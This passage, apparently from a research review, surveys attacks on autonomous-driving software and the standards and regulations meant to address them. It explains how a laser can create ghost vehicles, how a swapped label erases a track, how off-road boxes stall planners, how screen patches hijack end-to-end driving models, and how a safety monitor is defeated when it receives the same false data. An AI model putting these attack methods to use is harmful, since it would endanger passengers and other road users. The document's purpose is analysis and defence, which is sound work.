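| Distance | How close to the car the false event takes place | A false obstacle far ahead requires no immediate response |

An attack that succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames gets at most a medium rating for continuity. A tracker can raise that rating to high by filling short gaps. The error must also be close to the car to cause a collision or hard braking.

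These ratings are expert judgements, not probabilities. Two experts drew each graph separately and settled their differences. Fifteen outside researchers reviewed graphs of papers they had written or knew well, and at least 90% called them correct or largely correct on each point. Only 53% approved of how the graphs represent uncertainty, so the method is better at finding the weak step in an attack than at estimating how often the attack would work.

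### A ghost vehicle by two paths

An attacker can use a laser to create a false vehicle in a LiDAR's point cloud. On the direct path to a dangerous manoeuvre, the detector reports a vehicle just ahead, sensor fusion accepts the detection and the planner brakes hard. Hard braking requires the false vehicle to appear very close to the car, which is difficult to achieve against a modern LiDAR.

The second path starts with a moving ghost further away. The tracker links the false detections into a track with a speed and a direction, and the prediction software extends that track into the future. Suppose the ghost is travelling 15 metres ahead in the next lane, one metre from the lane line, and drifting towards the car's lane at one metre per second. Three seconds later it would be two metres inside the car's lane. The planner may then brake for the predicted collision, although none of the false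 points came near the car.

Zhang and colleagues consider the second path more feasible, but it requires more control. At ten scans a second, the attacker in this example has to shift the ghost ten centimetres with each scan for long enough that the tracker measures the drift. On both paths, sensor fusion must also give the LiDAR more weight than the camera. The group derived the second path from the graph and did not test it on a vehicle.

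### Errors that shrink

Much of the software between detector and brakes exists to cope with ordinary sensor noise, and it weakens brief attacks too. A simple filter for the position of a stationary object corrects the previous estimate a little with each new reading:

x̂ₜ = x̂ₜ₋₁ + K(zₜ − x̂ₜ₋₁)

Here zₜ is the new reading, x̂ₜ the estimate, and K a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of each reading. With K = 0.2, one reading two metres off moves the estimate by 40 centimetres. After five correct readings, the error falls to 13 centimetres. But if the attacker keeps the readings two metres off for ten frames, the estimate ends up almost 1.8 metres off.

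Baidu's Apollo smooths an object's path before predicting where it will go, and may skip prediction for an object that hardly moves. Zhang and colleagues therefore question a physical attack in which objects around a parked car made other software predict that the car would move off. Apollo would make no prediction for a parked car. Its neural predictor, which earlier attacks had fooled, also runs only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise the lanes largely determine the prediction.

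Researchers who combine a detector, a tracker and a predictor from separate projects can miss such details and overestimate how well their attack works. Even without these details, lasting errors are harder to cause than brief ones. One group that attacked prediction found it much harder to sustain an error over six frames than to cause it in one.

### Errors that grow

Prediction can also magnify a small error. If an attack adds 20 centimetres to an object's apparent movement over a tenth of a second, the object seems to have gained two metres per second. Its predicted position three seconds ahead is then off by six metres. Smoothing reduces this effect but also delays the response to a car that actually swerves.

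Zhang and colleagues demonstrated a different way for a perception error to grow, using nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives. They changed only the label of a nearby car, from "car" to "motorcycle". The tracker handled the two classes separately, so it started a new track for the supposed motorcycle. After half a second without a matching detection, it deleted the car's track and its movement history. The new track was still too short for the prediction software to use, so the system temporarily had no forecast for the car, even though it had detected it in every frame.

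This attack requires less than a hiding attack because the detector may keep reporting the object. It resembles the software fault in the Tempe accident, where changing labels kept the system from predicting a pedestrian's path. However, the group inserted the wrong label into the data instead of causing it with a patch, and no planner acted on the result. Trackers that don't separate objects by class might keep the original track.

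Errors in the car's estimate of its own position also spread, because the software uses that estimate to place everything else on the map. In a second test, the group shifted the estimate by less than a metre before detection and tracking. All the surrounding vehicles then seemed displaced, and in the group's example, the software predicted that one of them would accelerate towards the car. An attacker might cause such a shift by spoofing satellite navigation signals, without putting any object on the road.

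### Harmless objects that stop a planner

A planner can make a bad decision even when perception is correct. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) looks for ordinary objects that make a planner far too cautious. It calls the result semantic denial of service, in which the software runs normally but the car abandons a turn or a lane change, or stops for no good reason.

The clearest example comes from Apollo 5.0. To find out whether a lane is free, the planner adds a safety margin of 0.4 metres to every stationary object and compares the remaining width with the width of the car, 2.11 metres. Now put a cardboard box on each side of a lane 2.7 metres wide, just outside its edges. In the extreme case, the planner calculates

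2.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.9 metres

and treats the empty lane as blocked. If the road has no other lane, the car stops and stays there. Autoware had a similar flaw with a margin of 1.2 metres.

To find such flaws automatically, Wan and colleagues first needed a definition of "too cautious". They wrote rules of the form

safe to drive → do not stop

and spelled out "safe to drive" for each situation. In lane following, for example, all stationary objects must be off the road, and no pedestrian may be moving towards the car's lane. Their program, PlanFuzz, then places objects that satisfy these conditions and checks whether the planner stops anyway. After each attempt it measures how close the code came to a decision to stop, such as how many centimetres of free width were left, and keeps the most promising arrangements for the next round.

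PlanFuzz found nine flaws in two versions of Apollo and one version of Autoware, in 46 seconds on average. An ordinary testing tool that changed the same inputs without PlanFuzz's guidance found none in 24 hours. Seven of the flaws could stop a car permanently. At a junction with a stop sign, for instance, Apollo treated bicycles parked beside the road as traffic that had arrived first, and waited for them to go. In another case, a vehicle following close behind near the lane line could keep the car from changing lanes.

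During the search, the planner received the objects' true sizes and positions, so perception errors did not affect the results. The group then ran three of the attacks in a simulator with the complete driving software. Autoware stopped about ten metres before two boxes that were outside the lane. It had still not moved after half an hour, and the group confirmed from the code that it would stay stopped indefinitely.

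The experiments tested open-source planners from 2022 or earlier, so they don't show that a commercial robotaxi has the same flaws. Developers can also correct a margin once they know about it. However, Wan and colleagues cite a video of a Waymo car that got stuck for more than ten minutes beside traffic cones that weren't blocking its path. The display in the car showed the surroundings correctly, which suggests a planning problem, but Waymo had not published the cause. The car called for remote help twice, which made matters worse, and staff eventually had to come in person.

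### Cones on bonnets

People in San Francisco soon exploited this caution without a search program. In the summer of 2023, activists from Safe Street Rebel put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless Waymo and Cruise cars. The cars stopped and did not move until somebody removed the cone. In 2024, a passenger there filmed two men blocking her Waymo by standing in front of it.

A car that stays stopped with a cone on its bonnet or a person in front of it is behaving as its designers intended. The men exploited a rule that nobody would want to remove, whereas the off-road boxes work because of a faulty rule. A human driver would also have had to stop for the men, but could have sounded the horn, reversed or judged from their behaviour whether the passenger was in danger.

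### Leading a car to another destination

An attacker may prefer to keep the target car moving. *Beyond Crash*, the paper by Sun, Abdo and colleagues mentioned earlier, describes a route hijacking in which the attacker's vehicle stays about 12 metres ahead of the target and shows the patches on a rear screen. The target appears to drive normally, so a passenger in an unfamiliar city might not notice the hijacking.

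The group prepared patches for five steering directions, from left through straight ahead to right. They optimised each patch against deliberately unfavourable backgrounds and navigation signals, so that it would keep working as the scene changed. During the drive, a rear-facing camera on the leading vehicle measures the target's position. If l is the target's sideways distance from the attacker's route and Δθ the difference between its heading and the direction of that route, the required steering correction is

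Δφ = −k₁l − k₂Δθ

where k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the system responds to each error. The screen then shows the patch closest to that correction. A lane-keeping system works in much the same way, except that here the feedback loop runs through another vehicle's camera. If one patch has too little effect, the error grows and the system chooses a stronger one.

The attack targeted two models that steer from camera images, SimLingo (the vision-language-action model mentioned earlier) and a smaller network called TCP. Each model had its own route in the CARLA simulator, and the attacker's route differed from it at every junction. A hijack counted as successful if the model came within a small radius, such as six metres, of the attacker's destination.

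| Junctions on the attacker's route | SimLingo hijacked | TCP hijacked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| 2 | 12 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| 3 | 10 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| All routes | 34 of 39 | 34 of 39 |

Sun and colleagues attribute most of the failures to simulator crashes, traffic lights that separated the vehicles, and narrow roads. On one route they also varied the weather and light. The target followed the whole route in 11 of 14 conditions, but heavy rain blurred the patches, and a low sun changed their colours. Hijacked cars ran no red lights, but they committed a violation at two of five stop signs because they stopped behind the leading vehicle and not again at the line.

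Two features of the experiment make the headline result less certain. First, the attacker had the model's weights in the main tests. When the group tried patches from one version of TCP on two others, the target covered 79% to 100% of the attacker's route, but they tested only four routes. Second, the simulated tests had no control in which the leading vehicle drove the same route with a blank screen, so some of the success may come from a tendency to follow the car in front. There is still evidence that the patches mattered. The target's steering changed in the intended direction after 73% to 78% of patch changes, whereas a response unrelated to the patches would probably have matched about half the time.

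The physical test was much simpler. A model car instructed to go straight drove indoors behind another model car with a phone on its back. The "left" patch turned the following car's wheels left by 20.5 degrees on average, and the "right" patches turned them right by 10 to 13 degrees. This shows that such patches can work through a real camera, but the car had no set destination, so the test could not show whether they would make a car miss one.

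The gradient filter LGS, described in the previous section, reduced complete hijacks of TCP from 13 to 9 on 14 short routes. But in four of the five failed attacks, the car still covered 98% or 99% of the attacker's route. Comparing the car's position with its planned route should work better, since ordinary navigation software already detects missed turns. Sun and colleagues recommend such defences, which would combine the camera with maps, satellite positions and inertial readings. The car would still need a rule for responding to a deviation, because a road closure can also force it off its route.

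### One model in place of many

Both targets are end-to-end driving models. *AD²* (2026) notes that modular systems pass errors from stage to stage, whereas developers can train an end-to-end system as a whole. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes end-to-end systems as simpler but hard to interpret.

Engineers lose the object lists and tracks they could otherwise check, but some intermediate outputs remain. SimLingo and TCP produce a series of points for the car to drive through, and a conventional controller turns them into steering and acceleration. Other software can inspect those points before the car follows them.

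Single-model driving also removes hand-written assumptions that an attacker could exploit, such as a line of code that adds 0.4 metres to a cardboard box. But the model may have learned to drive just as timidly from cautious human drivers, and developers would have no line of code to correct. PlanFuzz worked quickly because it could measure how close the code was to a particular decision.

Closed-loop tests give evidence of weaknesses in both designs. Autoware stopped for the boxes, and Apollo hit the specially shaped cone described earlier. The route hijacks are the most detailed case for single models. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) tested two other single models, UniAD and VAD, in more than 500 scenes reconstructed from real traffic. Both did notably worse when surrounding vehicles cut in, braked suddenly or forced their way into the lane than they did in steady traffic. An image filter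 would not stop this attack, because it uses only the movement of other cars.

Other results are harder to apply to driving. *UniAda* (2026) reports steering errors of more than 3.5 degrees on 96.3% of images, but measured them on image sequences, not in a closed loop. According to *AD²*, research on attacks against end-to-end driving is recent and often assumes unrealistic white-box access. None of these experiments tested a modular system and a single model against the same attack in the same scenes, so they don't establish which design is safer.

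### A simple controller that can take over

Engineers can place a simpler system around whichever design steers the car. Salay and Czarnecki proposed a Simplex architecture that switches to a cautious fallback when the learned model's confidence is low. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses a second detector instead, so it can also switch when the model is confident but wrong.

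They examined four fatal collisions for which investigators had published reports. In three, the driving system had not detected a lorry or a barrier in its path. In the fourth, it ignored a pedestrian because its classifications kept changing. To avoid such a collision, the software only needs to detect that something solid is in the way, without identifying it. Their safety layer therefore uses a geometric program that separates LiDAR points on the ground from those above it, then groups the higher points into obstacles. The program contains no learned model and takes only 40 milliseconds per scan on one core of a small vehicle computer.

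Because the program follows fixed rules, engineers can calculate what it is certain to detect. In a simplified form, it finds every obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ ax + b

where a and b depend on the LiDAR. Take a = 0.01 and b = 0.1 metres, chosen only for illustration. The program then detects an obstacle half a metre high from 40 metres away. If the car needs half a second to respond and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, its top speed v must satisfy

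0.5v + v²/12 ≤ 40

which gives about 19 metres per second, or 69 km/h. Below that speed, the car can stop in time even if the learned detector misses the obstacle completely.

To give such a guarantee, Bansal and colleagues assume that data arrives on time and without loss. They leave the causes of detection faults, including attacks, outside their scope, and in their simulations they inserted the faults directly into the software.

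### Minimum safe distances

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) at Mobileye. It limits what a planner may do near other vehicles. Their 2017 paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, argues that test driving alone can't prove a car safe enough. To show a risk as low as one death in a billion hours, a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles and start again after every change to the planning software.

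RSS defines a safe gap by its worst case. The car in front brakes as hard as it reasonably can. The car behind accelerates throughout its response time and only then brakes, more gently. The gap is safe if they still don't touch:

d_min = max{0, v_r ρ + ½a_acc ρ² + (v_r + ρa_acc)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)}

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and a_acc is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b_min or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than b_max. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last gives the front car's braking distance.

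Suppose both cars travel at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a_acc = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. The terms are

6.9 + 0.25 + 27.7 − 12.1 ≈ 22.8 metres

If the gap becomes smaller, the rear car has half a second to respond and must then brake at 4 metres per second squared or more until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this never hits the one in front, provided the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_max. With several vehicles nearby, the software calculates a limit for each one and applies the strictest.

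Choosing b_max involves a trade-off. Setting it very high means assuming that the car in front could stop dead, which in this example increases the gap to almost 35 metres and would disrupt normal traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set parameters such as b_max.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to confirm the result for movement along a lane, and used the proof to derive monitors that can check a simulated car. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes the rules as related by assumption and guarantee. The safety guarantee holds only while the assumptions do, so an attacker can try to break one of them.

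### When the monitor has the same false data

RSS gets the gap from perception, and its proof, though correct, does not cover errors in that measurement. In the frustum attack described earlier, false LiDAR points made a car 20 metres ahead appear 25 metres away. With the numbers above, the monitor compares 25 metres with the required 22.8 and does nothing, although the true gap of 20 metres is already too short. If the front car now brakes at b_max, it comes to a stop and the rear car hits it at about 17 km/h in the formula's worst case.

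Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on redundancy here, using at least two independent subsystems to detect any object. As with fusion, this raises the question of whether the sensors are independent under attack.

A separate detector helps against some attacks even when it shares a sensor with the learned one. Learned detectors miss the specially shaped cone, but it still returns genuine laser echoes, so a geometric detector, which only checks for solid objects, would probably find it if the cone is tall enough. High-frequency removal destroys the genuine echoes, so both detectors receive a scan without the pedestrian. Bansal and colleagues leave a safety layer with several kinds of sensor for future work.

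Designers could give the monitor its own sensor, such as a radar that triggers the brakes without going through the main computer. Some limits, such as the limit on steering at high speed discussed earlier, don't require sensing the road. The steering limit wouldn't prevent a rear-end collision, but it would rule out the most violent manoeuvres.

### Handing over and stopping

When a monitor detects a fault that it can't resolve, the car can hand control to a person. At Level 2 the driver should already be watching. At Level 3 the driver may look away but has to take over on request. If the driver needs five seconds to take over, a car at 50 km/h travels 69 metres, so the system must be able to drive safely for that long without help. A handover is useful when a lane marking disappears further ahead than that, but not when the car detects a pedestrian 20 metres away.

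A driverless car can hand over only to remote staff, who may have a poor view of the scene and several other cars to attend to. Its last resort is to stop. A car stopped at the kerb bothers few people, but one stopped in a motorway lane may cause the collision it was trying to avoid. To pull over, the car also needs working perception, which it may have lost.

### When the attacker wants the stop

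Every fallback of this kind gives an attacker a way to stop the car, and the stop itself can endanger the people inside, as it did the passenger in San Francisco. The injected wall in Sato and colleagues' experiment kept a small automated vehicle stationary for as long as the attack lasted, and a safety layer that brakes for any solid object would also brake for such a wall. Wan and colleagues suggest motives ranging from damaging a competitor to political protest, and name motorway exits and the roads outside police and fire stations as places where a blocked lane would be especially harmful.

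Fallback still makes sense, because missing a pedestrian is usually much worse than waiting for a cardboard box, but the response should fit the danger. In the 2.7-metre lane, a car 2.11 metres wide has about 29 centimetres on each side. A planner that always requires 40 centimetres on each side would stop the car, but a planner could accept 25 at walking pace, when a slight touch would do little damage. The planner could also slow the car first and stop only if a second sensor confirms the obstacle, provided it starts slowing early enough to stop for a real one.

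None of this helps when people deliberately stand in front of the car. The remaining measures are outside the driving software: a remote operator who can see and speak to the people around the car, locked doors, and a quick call to the police. The car's cameras, which the attackers exploited, may later help to identify them.

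## What standards and regulators require

Engineering standards classify dangers by their cause, and this partly determines whether a manufacturer has to plan for people who deceive or obstruct its cars. The car industry divides these causes among three standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a failed chip or a programming mistake. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but a function performs too poorly for the situation. ISO/SAE 21434 covers deliberate attacks on a vehicle's electronics. None of the three is a law, but manufacturers often use them to show that they have met legal requirements.

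### One altered sign under three standards

Suppose stickers make a car's camera software miss a stop sign.

| Standard | Cause it covers | Does it cover the altered sign? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunction | No, if the hardware and software work as specified |
| ISO 21448 | Insufficient performance or foreseeable misuse | Yes, if the stickers are ordinary graffiti; the standard excludes cybersecurity threats |
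| ISO/SAE 21434 | Deliberate attack | Yes, if the analyst treats the sign as a way to attack the car's electronics |

Safety engineers therefore analyse the accidental sticker and security engineers analyse the deliberate one, although both may make the model fail in the same way. Each team could assume that the other has dealt with the problem. ISO 26262 requires the two teams to communicate but not to analyse the problem jointly. The workflow by Pavlitska and colleagues is meant to fill that gap.

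The teams also measure risk differently. Under ISO 26262, an analyst rates the severity of the harm (S) from 1 to 3, exposure to the situation (E) from 1 to 4, and the difficulty of avoiding the harm (C) from 1 to 3. The sum S + E + C determines how strict the safety requirements are. A sum of 10 gives the strictest level, D, and a sum of 7 gives the lowest, A. Lower sums require only ordinary quality management.

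Since exposure says little about an attacker who chooses the place and time, ISO/SAE 21434 uses the feasibility of the attack instead. One example formula in the standard is

R = 1 + I × F

where the impact I and the feasibility F each range from 0 to 2. A hidden stop sign could kill someone, so I = 2. With medium feasibility (F = 1.5) the risk is 4 out of 5, but with very low feasibility (F = 0) it is 1, the lowest possible value. The published evidence could support either rating, because sticker attacks often transferred between research models but mostly failed on commercial cars.

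ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the two safety standards to AI in road vehicles. Developers derive requirements for a model from the safety goals of the whole vehicle, and they specify and check its training data much as they would a physical component. They also have to monitor the model in use and argue that its remaining errors are acceptable. For the altered sign, developers might require the model to recognise partly covered signs, and test it on a dataset of them. The document deals mainly with errors, so a team that follows it still needs a security analysis for poisoned data.

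### The threat list in UN Regulation 155

UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition for selling vehicles in countries that apply it. By June 2023, 58 parties were applying it, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2023), a website that tracks vehicle regulations. In the EU, it has covered all new cars since July 2024.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires vehicle manufacturers to have a certified cybersecurity management system, and the certificate lasts at most three years. For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must assess the risks, protect against them and test the protection. An annex lists the threats that every assessment has to consider, and three of its entries concern false sensor input.

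| Threat on the list | Measure on the list | An attack that the measure may not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofed messages, including satellite navigation | Verify the authenticity and integrity of messages | Replay of genuine satellite signals |
| Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Security controls on systems with remote access | Laser pulses fired at a LiDAR |
| Manipulated sensor information, for example with a magnet near a gearbox sensor | Prevent and detect unauthorised access | A scratch on an exposed camera lens |

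The list includes manipulated sensor input, but not misleading road signs, projections, patches or poisoned training data. Manufacturers can't ignore these, because they must also consider "any other relevant risk" and find another measure if a listed one is insufficient. A poisoned model from a supplier might also count as software engineered to enable an attack. However, UNECE defines cyber security as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, so a manufacturer could argue that a sticker on a sign falls outside the regulation.

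UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to protect the authenticity and integrity of software updates, and to check whether an update affects anything that an authority has already approved. These requirements apply to new perception models as well as ordinary code, but a genuine, signed update can still contain a backdoor.

Governments are still working on both regulations. In an April 2026 paper, the UK pointed out that Regulation 155 covers risks from suppliers but not from the operators of driverless fleets, who are customers. An attacker who broke into an operator's computers might send unauthorised requests to its cars. In a May paper, Germany asked who would remain responsible for a car's security if its manufacturer went out of business. GlobalAutoRegs lists both papers. Neither regulation was among those that the Council of the EU expected the UN forum to amend in June 2026.

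### Rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes them as common safety requirements with a shared validation method. The rules consist of two parallel texts, the first of which, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise each other's approvals. The second, Global Technical Regulation 26, also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

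The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation 185 on 30 July. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, so it is not in force at the end of 2026. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the secretary of the responsible working party told AFP he expected it to take effect in January 2027.

An automated system must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). A car that missed a stop sign because it had a few stickers on it would probably fall short of this standard, but one that stopped at a convincing fake sign would not, since a careful driver would stop there too.

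Manufacturers must present a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The new rules on cybersecurity are consistent with Regulations 155 and 156, according to *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT. If so, they probably inherit the gaps in the threat list. A UN task force still had these cybersecurity requirements on its agenda in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The EU already had its own approval procedure for fully automated vehicles, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

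**The EU AI Act.** Article 15 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, against attacks on learned models, including data poisoning, tampered pretrained components and adversarial examples.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not apply directly to type-approved cars. Article 2 exempts products covered by certain older laws, including those on vehicles and aviation, from most of the Act. The Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws, so protection against adversarial examples could become binding for cars later. Medical devices were on a different list when the EU adopted the Act in 2024, and Article 15 applies to them in full if they are high-risk. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving them to the same list as cars.

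The EU has also postponed these duties. The National Law Review, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products, 2 August 2028. The original deadline for AI in regulated products was August 2027.

In the United States, no federal vehicle safety standard covers cybersecurity. The road safety agency, NHTSA, can order a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk, but it does not approve cars before they go on sale. Its voluntary 2022 cybersecurity guidance is more specific than the UN list. In it, NHTSA advises manufacturers to consider altered road signs, blinded cameras, LiDAR spoofing and false detections by machine-learning models.

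On 31 July 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on new voluntary guidance for automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs lists 15 possible chapters for the guidance, from work zones to remote assistance, and none has cybersecurity in its title. NHTSA is accepting comments until July 2027.

A binding 2025 Commerce Department rule bans cars with certain communication and automated driving software linked to China or Russia starting in model year 2027, and those with communication hardware with such links starting in model year 2030. The rule may keep out components that a hostile government has secretly tampered with, but it does not address the risk that American software will misread a sign.

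**China.** The national standard GB 44495-2024 has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026, and types approved earlier have until January 2028 to comply. Like Regulation 155, it requires a management system, but it also specifies technical requirements and test methods for external connections, communications, software updates and data. A tester can check, for example, whether a car rejects a tampered update. These requirements do not cover what the camera films.

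### Medical devices and aircraft

Since 2023, US law has required manufacturers of connected medical devices to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for handling vulnerabilities and a list of software components. FDA guidance also recommends a threat model, penetration tests and checks on the integrity of incoming data.

In January 2025, the FDA added draft guidance for devices with AI functions. The agency names data poisoning and model evasion as threats, and asks manufacturers to describe their training and test data. It also suggests testing the software with malformed inputs, but such tests would not show how the software handles inputs that are well-formed but false, such as the lung scans that Mirsky and colleagues altered.

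The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, and they are not yet binding. An applicant would define the conditions in which a model will operate, show that the training data represents them completely, test the model's stability, and monitor whether its inputs stay within the defined range. The proposal demands stricter evidence about inputs than Regulation 155 does. But like other checks for unfamiliar data, these checks could miss a false runway marking, because it could be well within the range. The agency's approach therefore includes a separate analysis of security risks specific to AI.

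### Process duties and fixed tests

Regulation 155 requires the manufacturer to test whether its measures are effective, and the approval authority must test a vehicle to confirm that the documented measures are in place. The authority tests a sample, focusing on the risks that the manufacturer's own assessment rates as high. A manufacturer that considers sign attacks barely feasible might therefore never have its vehicles tested against them.

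None of these rules prescribes a physical attack test, such as driving past a sign with an adversarial patch or aiming a laser at a LiDAR. Ordinary safety regulation does prescribe physical tests. For example, UN Regulation 152, on automatic emergency braking, specifies tests with car and pedestrian targets and limits the speed at which the vehicle may still hit them.

**The case for flexible rules.** In UNOG's *UNECE Press conference* (2024), a UNECE representative said that technology-neutral regulations keep competition fair. A camera-only car and one with four LiDARs would need different attack tests. Manufacturers could also tune a model to a published attack pattern without making it more robust, and a pattern designed for one model may have no effect on another. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed a management system for AI in vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one advantage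 is that each product would not need separate AI tests and model updates would not need new approvals.

Manufacturers also have a practical interest, because they want to use the same evidence in different markets. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that their international association, OICA, welcomed the automated driving rules for connecting different certification systems. It also quotes Japan's representative as saying that the rules rely less on strict tests and pass/fail criteria than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service.

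Measurable requirements would help auditors judge evidence about AI. Approval authorities lack a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI, according to a proposal for a UN working group on AI in vehicles, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*. In a UN forum session documented by GlobalAutoRegs, a speaker noted that several older regulations, including those on steering and emergency braking, already require a safety assessment but don't specify how to assess AI.

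Even the new rules are incomplete. In September 2026, the UK identified requirements in Regulation 185 that had no matching provisions for assessing them. Japan asked for a discussion of end-to-end driving systems because it is hard to reproduce their decisions or find the cause of an accident. Two manufacturers could therefore present very different evidence about the same attack, leaving buyers with no common figure to compare.

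A fixed test would have to be large to mean much. Suppose an attack fails in all n runs. To conclude with 95% confidence that its success rate is below q, the tester needs

(1 − q)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For q = 1%, this takes 299 runs. At two minutes each, the runs would take about ten hours and cover one pattern, one sign and one kind of weather. Most combinations in the commercial car tests had three failed runs, which rule out only success rates above 63%.

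A mixed approach could avoid some of these problems. The regulation might set how often a car must recognise a sign under attack, while test laboratories keep the attack patterns secret and replace them regularly. Manufacturers already have to give authorities enough confidential information to carry out their checks, so a laboratory might also use knowledge of the model to design attacks, which would be a much harder test than most outside researchers can run. Germany's information security agency, the BSI, has written guidelines on the practical evaluation of AI security in cars. GlobalAutoRegs' *Working Party on Automated and Connected Vehicles* records that these were before the UN working party in January 2025. The UN's AI group has so far produced a draft list of risks in specification, training, data management, testing and use, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

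### How findings reach manufacturers

Outside researchers find many of these weaknesses and usually tell the manufacturer before they publish, a practice called coordinated disclosure. US law requires an FDA applicant's plan for handling vulnerabilities to include it. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to monitor new threats, respond within a reasonable time and report to the authority at least once a year. It does not require a public contact for researchers or the publication of these reports.

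The process for handling a software flaw is fairly clear. Researchers can show the code that fails, and the manufacturer can repair it, as Tesla did with the main vulnerability behind the gamepad attack. The process is less clear when an image deceives a camera. Nassi and colleagues reported their projected signs to Mobileye and say the company replied that there was no vulnerability, because the system had seen an image of a sign and recognised it. Tesla told Tencent Keen Security Lab that the false lane markings were not a realistic concern, because a driver could take over at any time.

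Both answers have some merit, but they leave someone else responsible for dealing with the attack, and Tesla's argument would not work for a driverless car.

Confidentiality agreements can make it difficult to find out whether a flaw has been fixed. Under Wang and colleagues' agreement with the manufacturers, for example, car owners cannot learn from the study whether theirs is the model that missed stop signs or whether the manufacturer has fixed it. Such agreements may encourage manufacturers to cooperate, but an approval authority could require the manufacturer to report the repair without publishing the attack pattern.
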